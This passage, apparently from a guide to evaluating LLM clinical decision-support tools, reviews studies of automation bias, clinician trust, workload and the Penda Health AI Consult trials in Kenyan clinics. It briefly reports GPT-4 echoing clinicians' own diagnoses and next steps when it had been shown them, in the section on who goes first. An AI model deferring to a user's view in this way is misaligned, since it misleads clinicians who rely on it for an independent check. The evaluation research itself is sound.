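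Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average across all cases. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores on the flawed ones fell by about 28 points. The errors lowered these physicians' scores despite their twenty hours of training, but the study had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object in their reply that wrong information from any source has this effect. For example, a physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for the right one, but this would not be called automation bias.

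The trial could not settle this because both groups received AI advice. The gap between their scores, 85% and 73%, also combines two effects. Physicians given flawed advice were misled in some cases, and they also missed the correct advice the other group received. If the same physicians would have scored 75% with no advice, ten of the 12 points would be help they never received, and only two would be harm from wrong advice. Their real unaided score is unknown, so the split could be very different.

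| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice and right AI advice | Being misled, plus missing out on help |
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | Being misled |
| Wrong AI advice and the same wrong advice from a colleague | Any extra effect of the advice coming from a machine |

The last comparison would settle whether the term "automation bias" is justified. Physicians would read identical wrong advice under different source labels. The term would fit if they followed the advice more often when they believed it came from an AI.

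### What happened when only the label differed

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran that comparison with chest X-rays. They showed 265 physicians eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice sharply reduced diagnostic accuracy, and the labelled source of the advice made no significant difference. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. Physicians in 2021 may also have viewed AI differently from those who now use it every week, so the experiment is worth repeating with advice from an LLM.

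The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. Individual physicians also differed widely. On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists got both wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, in internal or emergency medicine, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. An average over-reliance rate can therefore hide a group of doctors whom the tool misleads nearly every time, though two cases per person are too few to identify them reliably.

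To measure what clinicians would decide without advice, evaluators can run the tool in the background and hide its answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion. When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time, because doctors and AI tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases.

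Without the hidden condition, the AI would have appeared to mislead doctors in more than half of these consultations. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of its influence, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the visible AI made the doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis among their top three (74.6% against 62.3%).

Wrong advice can harm a patient if a doctor accepts it, whether it comes from an AI or a person. Hospitals still need to know whether the source affects doctors' judgment, because the remedies differ. Training about AI should help if doctors trust machines more than they should, but if they are vulnerable to any confident wrong statement, they need a quick way to check the advice or a warning when it is doubtful.

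*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

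The warning may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other LLMs had a good chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A hospital considering this kind of warning should test it on errors the tool has actually made.

### What written cases miss

Almost all of this evidence comes from vignettes, and clinicians may rely on advice differently at work, partly because of time pressure. In the two GPT-4 trials, physicians with the chatbot typically spent between nine and 13 minutes on a case and had nothing else to do. In a clinic, that time also has to cover talking to the patient, examining them and writing the note. A hurried doctor might accept advice without checking it, or might never open the tool. Evaluators can test this by setting a realistic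 time limit and adding interruptions.

Vignette studies may overstate over-reliance in some respects and understate it in others. No patient is harmed when a participant gets a vignette wrong, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based study has a limited ability to capture the risk in a real decision. A doctor who will have to answer for a missed case of sepsis might check more carefully, or might follow the tool because rejecting it would be harder to defend afterwards. With a real patient, the doctor can also check a tool's unlikely diagnosis by asking another question or repeating the examination, which a vignette doesn't allow.

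The rate of AI errors is usually unrealistic too. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed-advice group of the Qazi trial, a quarter in the X-ray experiment and about a fifth in the dermatology study. Errors this frequent may make doctors suspicious, when they might otherwise stop checking after seeing 50 good answers in a row.

This affects the number of harmful decisions as well as the rate. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If doctors follow 40% of its wrong advice, as in the worked example, that advice leads to 20 wrong decisions. If they check less because errors are rare, and follow 70%, it leads to 35. A trial in which the tool is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases would produce 200 wrong decisions at the 40% rate. It would greatly overstate the total harm while understating the share of wrong advice that doctors follow.

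A study with a realistic error rate needs many more cases. The earlier example of testing an explanation needed about 290 decisions on wrong advice in each group, which would take about 5,800 cases per group if the tool is wrong 5% of the time. A smaller study could give each clinician a long run of mostly right advice, place the planted errors late, and not say how many there are.

Reliance measures also miss some of a tool's value. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a useful test because of it. A two-step study that records only the diagnosis would show no effect. Researchers can observe such actions in live use, as when they tracked adherence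 to alerts in Kenyan clinics.

The six clinics' plan allows clinicians to follow at most 10% of planted wrong suggestions in simulation. In the hidden-advice results, clinicians sometimes reached the same wrong answer without help, so the clinics should count only cases in which the clinician's first answer was right. If 40 clinicians each see three planted errors and are right at first in three-quarters of those cases, 90 decisions will count. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the clinics could accept no more than four switches from a right answer to the planted wrong one, and slightly fewer if the same few clinicians account for most of them. Because a clinician who ignores the tool completely would get a perfect score on this test, the clinics should also set a limit on under-reliance.

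## What makes clinicians trust or distrust the system

The six clinics can count how often their clinicians follow wrong advice, but they can't tell from the count why it happens. Trust, meaning a clinician's attitude towards the system, may be part of the reason. Trust and reliance don't always go together, though. A doctor may follow a tool despite doubting it because questioning its advice takes time. Doctors may also rarely open a tool they admire because it needs a separate login.

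### How evaluators measure trust

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) is a questionnaire with 20 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twelve measure positive attitudes, such as interest in using AI and the belief that it benefits society. The other eight measure negative attitudes, such as the belief that AI is dangerous or makes many errors. Evaluators score the two sets separately because a person can be both enthusiastic and worried. The statements are about AI in general, so a doctor with a very positive score could still think their clinic's antibiotic tool is useless.

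Evaluators often measure trust in a particular tool by asking a single question about it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 cases with an LLM's recommendation and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. They also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use. They did both before seeing an expert medical board's recommendations, so their trust ratings reflect how convincing the LLM was rather than how often it agreed with the board.

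Clinicians' ratings of advice can also reflect their opinions of AI. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 67 doctors and therapists rated treatment advice that they knew came from ChatGPT. The study included no human advice for comparison, so a low score could mean that the advice was poor or that the rater disliked chatbots.

Asking clinicians whether they would use the tool is a closer measure of their behaviour, but their answers depend on convenience as well as trust. Interviews can separate the two, although people don't always know what influences them.

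Average trust can rise even if no clinician's trust changes. Suppose 20 clinicians rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and another 20 rate theirs at 2, for an average of 3. If ten of the clinicians who answered 2 stop using the tool and skip the next survey, the average rises to 3.3. Evaluators should therefore survey people who have stopped using the tool and compare each person's answers over time.

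Trust can also rise while decisions get worse. A doctor sees immediately that an answer is quick and well written, but may not learn for weeks that it missed something. If the patient goes elsewhere, the doctor may never find out. After months of apparently good answers, the doctor may trust the tool more and check its answers less often.

### Physicians who kept following a wrong classification

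Immediate feedback did not correct misplaced trust in two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In total, 223 physicians recruited online treated a made-up disease with a made-up drug. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. The physicians were told that an AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. They decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

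The AI was fictional, and its labels were uninformative because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment: drug works | Second experiment: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery, treated / untreated | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
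| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly" / "barely" sensitive | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. Physicians gave the drug to fewer "barely sensitive" patients, so at these treatment rates about 14 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. To notice the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

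In the second experiment, a physician also had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones. A physician who counted only recoveries after treatment would see about 16 in one group and eight in the other. Physicians who gave the drug to more "barely sensitive" patients tended to rate it as more effective for them, which is consistent with counting only those recoveries.

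After the first experiment, the physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, although the outcomes had contradicted it throughout. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI, as measured by the GAAIS, gave higher ratings. But neither the reliability ratings nor the GAAIS scores significantly predicted how closely a physician followed the AI's labels, measured by how differently they treated the two groups. A study of this size could have missed a weak relationship, particularly for positive attitudes, where the result was close to significance (p = 0.07).

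No group saw the same labels from another source, so the experiments do not show whether the physicians followed the labels because they came from an AI. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels that it did not explicitly describe as AI-based. The physicians had no patient histories to check, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed that it had. Doctors in a real clinic have more information about each patient, but they rarely make 60 decisions in a row and see the outcome of each one immediately.

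### Advice labelled as AI or human

In a randomized study described in the news article *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human. The article's summary doesn't specify the kind of AI or the number of physicians, and a small study could miss a modest difference.

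The label also made little difference to what doctors did in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment described earlier, although radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. The difference in ratings between the two studies could mean that doctors have become more comfortable with AI since then, or that internists and radiologists differ. Hospitals should therefore not expect an "AI-generated" label to make clinicians check advice more carefully.

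### Overall accuracy and accuracy in similar cases

In an experiment with 272 participants, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Describing the AI's performance in earlier cases that resembled the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions, although hospitals often give clinicians this information so that they will trust a tool the right amount.

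An invented example shows why. Suppose the clinics' tool has handled 1,000 past cases and was right in 90% of them.

| Past cases | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Patients taking no interacting drugs | 950 | 874 (92%) |
| Patients taking warfarin or another interacting drug | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

For a patient who takes warfarin, a doctor can tell from the 52% figure, but not from the 90% figure, that the answer needs checking even if the tool states high confidence.

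The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have shown the benefit. Similarly, the reliability rating in the classification experiments did not show the harm.

The paper's argument is about physicians, but its abstract refers only to "participants", who may not have been clinicians. The clinics should test the idea on their own staff before relying on it. The traffic-light warning described earlier did help physicians, but it combined overall accuracy with a rating of each recommendation, so it is unclear which part helped.

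Accuracy in similar cases is also harder to calculate than overall accuracy. Someone has to establish the right answer for each past case and decide which cases count as similar. With only 50 similar cases, a measured accuracy of 52% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 37% to 66%. When the supplier replaces the model, the clinics have to start collecting cases again.

### What clinicians say builds or breaks trust

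Clinicians often judge a tool by whether it agrees with what they already know. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians about using AI chatbots in clinical decisions. The title of their paper, *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, comes from one physician's description of this check. Rahdari and colleagues observed clinicians doing something similar, scanning an answer for a detail that confirmed their view.

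Doctors can best check the system's answers against their own knowledge in the cases where they need the least help. A family doctor who treats bladder infections every week will notice a wrong first-choice antibiotic. The same doctor may not know how a rarely used heart drug interacts with the antibiotic, so may accept a wrong answer that sounds familiar or reject a right one that is surprising.

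Clinicians also learn what a tool can do by trying it. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews held in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians experimented with AI systems and developed informal expertise. They wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance metrics.

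Trust based on experience depends on which errors clinicians notice. If a tool gets a patient's age wrong, every reader will notice, and some may stop using it. Few may notice if it omits a urine culture, though the omission could do more harm. The clinics could correct for this by regularly telling staff about errors reviewers found in the tool's answers, including those nobody noticed at the time.

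Citations can also build trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians whose first answer was wrong accepted the system's correct answer 77% of the time when they judged that a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. As described earlier, physicians also accepted wrong answers more often when a citation seemed to support them, so an evaluator who measured only whether citations increased trust would count both effects as successes.

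### Who is liable and who approved the tool

A doctor may follow advice for legal reasons without trusting it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in a 2024 policy that physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from their use of AI. In the same policy, the federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain precisely how an AI reached its recommendation (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

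That policy gives doctors a reason to be cautious about following AI, but rejecting its advice carries legal risk too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors may judge their colleagues similarly. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, German physicians rated how reasonable another physician's hypothetical decision was. Accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care scored 6.03 on average, and rejecting it scored 5.31. Rejecting it also scored lower than accepting an AI's advice to depart from standard care. These ratings are not court verdicts, but a doctor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow doubtful advice.

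The clinics should therefore ask staff whether they would feel able to reject the tool's advice, separately from whether they trust the tool. They could also let doctors record a short reason for rejecting advice, which would help doctors defend their decisions later and help the clinics find the tool's errors.

Clinicians can also rely on an institution's approval of a system instead of judging it themselves. Mingels and Penders found that trust and accountability were largely delegated to institutions, while clinicians reported limited legal and organizational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. Mistakes may be missed if a hospital approves a tool expecting doctors to catch its errors, while the doctors assume that an approved tool makes few. An approval notice could reduce this risk by stating which patients and decisions the evaluators included in their tests, what errors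 they found, and what they expect doctors to check.

### When to measure trust, and in whom

Evaluators should measure trust and reliance together before launch, soon after the first serious error, and again after several months of use. A single survey cannot show whether trust is growing or recovering from an error. To measure reliance, the clinics would need to run a short session of new simulated cases each time, with wrong advice in some of them. Clinicians should answer the trust questions before the session, because spotting a planted error could change their answers.

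The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| When | Average trust (1–5) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 3.2 | 60% | 20% |
| After three months | 4.1 | 80% | 50% |
| Two weeks after the first serious error | 2.7 | 50% | 15% |
| After a year | 4.0 | 80% | 20% |

At three months, clinicians follow more of the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong. After the serious error they follow less of its right and wrong advice, so some patients miss out on good advice. Clinicians are much better at rejecting wrong advice by the one-year point than at three months, but trust scores alone would not show this improvement because they are almost the same at both points. The clinics would need about 40 decisions on wrong advice at each point to distinguish 50% from 20%, and more for smaller changes.

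If the serious error happens at only one of the six clinics, the other five can serve as a comparison. A drop in trust at all six might have another cause, such as the software running slowly that week or a story in the news. Interviews at the affected clinic should include staff who only heard about the error, since they may react differently from those who saw it. If reliance later rises, clinicians may have learned when the tool is dependable, or they may have lost some of their own skill.

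Evaluators should report results by clinicians' seniority and profession. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, which tested an image-based AI, not an LLM, clinicians could change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's.

| | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
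| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Junior and senior residents accepted the AI's diagnosis about equally often, but juniors were right much less often when they rejected it. Better training in ear disease might help juniors, whereas a general warning to be more sceptical of AI could lead them to reject more correct answers.

Small groups limit what the clinics can conclude. With 12 nurse practitioners, the average trust rating would be uncertain by about 0.7 points either way on the five-point scale, if their ratings vary as much as the physicians' reliability ratings did in the first classification experiment. The clinics would learn more by following each nurse practitioner over time and interviewing those whose trust or reliance changes sharply.

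## Measuring effects on time, workload and the order of work

Clinicians who trust a tool may still stop using it if it slows them down. A hospital therefore needs to know how long the advice takes to read and check, how often it interrupts people, and whether staff still use it on a busy day. Software logs can provide much of this information with little effort, but they don't capture work done away from the screen.

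### What to measure and how

| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation time | Timestamps in the record, from opening it to signing the plan | An open record does not mean that someone is working on it |
| Time spent checking advice | Screen recordings, or logs of the sources clinicians open | Misses a phone call to a pharmacist |
| Interruptions | An observer's count, plus logged pop-ups | A count ignores bad timing |
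| Alerts shown and overridden | Alert logs compared with the final plan | Overriding a bad alert is good care |
| Share of eligible cases in which clinicians use the tool | Usage logs divided by the visits the tool covers | Depends on which visits count as eligible |
| Mental workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire | Measures how hard the work felt |
| Usability | SUS questionnaire | Says nothing about whether the advice is right |

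Pevnick, Cohen and colleagues combined two of these methods in a busy urban emergency department. An observer recorded what physicians did during their shifts, and the electronic health record's event logs captured their computer use afterwards. Clinics need both measurements because a tool that shortens visits may leave physicians with more notes to finish in the evening.

Clinicians' own estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than measured times. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, physicians rated an AI assistant 4.27 out of 5 for saving time, but the study did not compare the assistant directly with the reference tools they already used.

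Usage figures can also overstate how much a tool is used if they leave out people who stopped using it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, of whom 18 used the LLM daily and five stopped after trying it. The average of 2.3 conversations a day covers only the active physicians and excludes those five. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026) advises asking how often a tool's output is ignored, overridden or unavailable. Evaluators should count these separately, because an answer that never loaded can look the same in the logs as one the doctor ignored.

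### What the two questionnaires score

In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate six aspects of a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings, from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a heavier load. On the standard form, the performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a higher rating means worse performance and raises the score.

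The average can hide a trade-off. Suppose a doctor's ratings without a tool, in the order above, are 70, 10, 60, 30, 60 and 40. With the tool, mental demand falls to 50, frustration rises to 60 and the other four ratings stay the same. The average is 45 in both cases, so evaluators should report all six ratings.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", are favourable, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable.

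SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − rating) for even statements]

A clinician who rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 scores 75. Ticking the same box for all ten statements gives a score of 50, whichever box it is, so evaluators should check for identical answers before they interpret an average near 50.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used both questionnaires to test AICare with 16 clinicians and trainees in China. AICare uses a conventional risk model to predict either death within a year for dialysis patients or premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The LLM's only role is to write up the risk model's findings. Each participant assessed five past cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's data.

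Average workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 with AICare, a statistically significant difference, but participants were no faster. The 12 with usable screen recordings took 118 seconds per case with AICare and 113 without it. Participants also felt more confident with AICare, but the accuracy results covered only eight of them and were too uncertain to show an improvement. AICare may have felt easier because it drew charts of each patient's history, which the static summary lacked. A comparison with the same charts and no AI would separate the effect of the charts from that of the AI.

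The average time also combined two groups that worked differently. Nine senior clinicians took 18 seconds longer per case with AICare and inspected more of the underlying data. Three junior clinicians took 36 seconds less and inspected less of the data. Neither change in time was statistically significant, but the pattern is a reason not to count faster work as a benefit until someone has checked the decisions.

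The average System Usability Scale (SUS) score was 64, which Zhu and colleagues call marginally acceptable. It was 72 at a regional hospital and about 55 in the two departments of a leading national hospital, where one chief physician described the LLM's suggestions as "boilerplate".

### A time budget

Suppose a tool's advice saves two minutes in most visits. In the others, the doctor doubts the advice and spends six minutes checking it, and the visit saves nothing to offset this. If s is the share of visits with checking, the average change in minutes per visit is:

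6s − 2(1 − s) = 8s − 2

The tool breaks even when 25% of visits are checked. If the checked visits also saved the usual two minutes, it would break even when a third of visits are checked.

| Visits with checking | Mean change per visit | Change over 20 visits | Median change per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes saved | 40 minutes saved | 2 minutes saved |
| 10% | 1.2 minutes saved | 24 minutes saved | 2 minutes saved |
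| 25% | None | None | 2 minutes saved |
| 40% | 1.2 minutes lost | 24 minutes lost | 2 minutes saved |

A mean time saving of zero could mean that the tool affects nobody's time, or that some doctors gain as much time as others lose. For example, of two doctors with equal numbers of visits, one might check the tool's output 10% of the time and gain 24 minutes a day, while the other checks it 40% of the time and loses 24 minutes. The second doctor may be more careful, or may see more patients with complicated medication. Doctors save the most time when they never check the output, so a hospital that rewards speed alone will encourage over-reliance.

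The median is even less informative here, because it shows a two-minute saving as long as doctors check fewer than half of the visits. The six clinics use median time in their pass mark for workload, so they should add the mean and the 90th percentile, which only the longest tenth of visits exceed. No visit happens both with and without the tool, so the clinics cannot observe the saving in a single visit and have to compare whole distributions of visit times between similar groups.

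### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

The order of work may affect time as well as accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, the 70 clinicians scored three points higher when GPT-4 gave its analysis before they gave theirs than when it gave its analysis after. That gap could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about ten points or more.

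Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the team excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the clinician-first group, so excluding them made the groups less comparable. The trial did not separately report how long clinicians took without AI, so it cannot show whether either order saves time overall.

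Asking the clinician first has another drawback if the AI is given the answer. GPT-4 tended to repeat the clinician's diagnoses, as described earlier, and also their proposed next steps. Its analysis included all of the clinician's next steps in 52% of sampled encounters when it had been given them, and in 24% when it had not. The team made this comparison after the trial, using 58 encounters from only two of the six cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

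A hospital can avoid the problem without making the clinician wait. The software can send the case to the model while the clinician is still writing, then show the model's answer only after the clinician has finished. The trial showed that prompting the model to ignore what it has already read is a weaker safeguard.

Some hospitals may prefer clinicians to interpret a case before consulting the AI, even if scores are slightly lower. Hadar (2026), in *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* ("First interpret it yourselves, then turn to the AI"), reports on an Israeli health conference where senior figures warned that AI could erode trainees' skills. A one-hour experiment cannot test for that, so evaluators would have to measure how well clinicians work without the tool before they start using it and again months later.

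### From a button to a background check

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried two ways of using an LLM during patient visits. In the first version of its AI Consult tool, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record and chose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the logs of 258,106 visits in 2024 and collected the views of 42 staff.

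Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, with training and support from colleagues. Those percentages include dental, laboratory and other visits in which staff rarely used it, so use in ordinary consultations was probably higher. Clinicians chose the short summary for 61% of requests and the comprehensive version for 15%.

Nine staff thought AI Consult could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. Both could be right, and timing only the consultation would miss the time saved for the colleague.

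Some clinicians used the button only for cases they found difficult. This saves effort, but a doctor who is confidently wrong will not ask for help, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend alternatives to waiting for clinicians to ask. Clinicians' ratings would not have revealed this problem, because 99.5% were positive and clinicians could rate the tool only after using it.

Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this version in about 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Whenever one of these clinicians finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviewed the visit so far and returned one of three colours.

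- Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns and appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem and opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of these checks right. It first considered running them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to help, and engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds.

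### What active rollout changed

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one section was still red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, which provided a comparison group. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect.

Penda then began an active rollout. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached users, managers followed up with clinicians who ignored alerts, and each user saw how their rate ranked against their peers'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

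Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The approximate error rates below are derived from these.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction after active rollout began | Relative reduction in the first month |
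|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

Even with the tool, physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The fall in errors is encouraging, but it does not show what the software would achieve alone, because the clinicians who had AI Consult also received coaching and rankings on its use, and the technical fixes came at about the same time as the active rollout. Separating these effects would require a third group with coaching but no AI.

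Better note-taking could also explain part of the improvement. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and the physicians rating the visits could judge only what was written down. A clinician who asked about a cough but did not record it would seem to have made an error. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where missing notes matter most. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

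The alert colours only partly matched the physicians' judgement. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. By this standard, clinicians who overrode a red alert about a diagnosis were right more than half the time. For the choice of tests, the colours did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A hospital that uses "left in red" as a target should keep checking it against independent reviews, or staff may learn to satisfy the software instead of improving care.

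The extra care took time, and median attending time was 16.4 minutes with the tool compared with 13.0 minutes without it. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need 68 more minutes.

Korom and colleagues found that the difference in time was concentrated in visits with many checks, and they inferred that clinicians spent the time responding to alerts. That is plausible, but changing a plan after an alert triggers another check. The number of checks is therefore partly a result of the tool, which makes it a poor basis for matching visits between the groups. A clinic with a full waiting room would still have to decide whether the reduction in errors justified seeing fewer patients or hiring more staff.

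### An emergency department where use declined

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a four-week test of SHAKED in an emergency department. SHAKED is built on several LLMs, so its results are more relevant to the clinics' tool than AICare's are. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, gives the main figures. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system.

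Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Use also fell within shifts. The odds that a physician would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

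Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours on shift do not directly measure tiredness. The department may also have been more crowded later in the shift, or physicians may have had more patients to manage at once. Fatigue within shifts would not explain the decline from week to week unless the shifts became longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases the system helped with. They were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that some of the decline was selective.

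Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Low use makes this result hard to interpret. If the system saved 20 minutes per patient when physicians used it, but they used it for only 30% of patients, the average saving would be six minutes, which is easy to miss in stays of nearly five hours. Comparing only the patients for whom physicians used the system would not solve this, because physicians chose those patients.

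SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, has proposed leaving one step of each decision to the doctor, so that doctors keep practising their own reasoning (Shahaf, 2026, *בני אדם טועים יותר*, "Humans make more mistakes"). The extra step might preserve skill, but it could also give a physician in the eighth hour of a shift another reason not to open the system. Evaluators could test this by randomly assigning shifts to versions with and without the step, then comparing use in the first and last hours. They should also log how many patients each physician has at the time, to help separate the effect of a long shift from that of a crowded department.

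## Trials in real clinics: care quality and patient outcomes

A tool can fit well into a clinic's workflow without improving patients' health. Evaluators have to follow real patients after their visits to find out whether it helps them, and few have done so. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of AI tools of all kinds, and only five measured any patient outcomes. The most informative trial of an LLM tool so far took place in Kenya.

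### How the Kenyan trial worked

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the background version of AI Consult in 16 of Penda Health's clinics. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine). For 52 of the officers, AI Consult checked the record as described earlier, again using GPT-4o. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. Unlike the earlier study in these clinics, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

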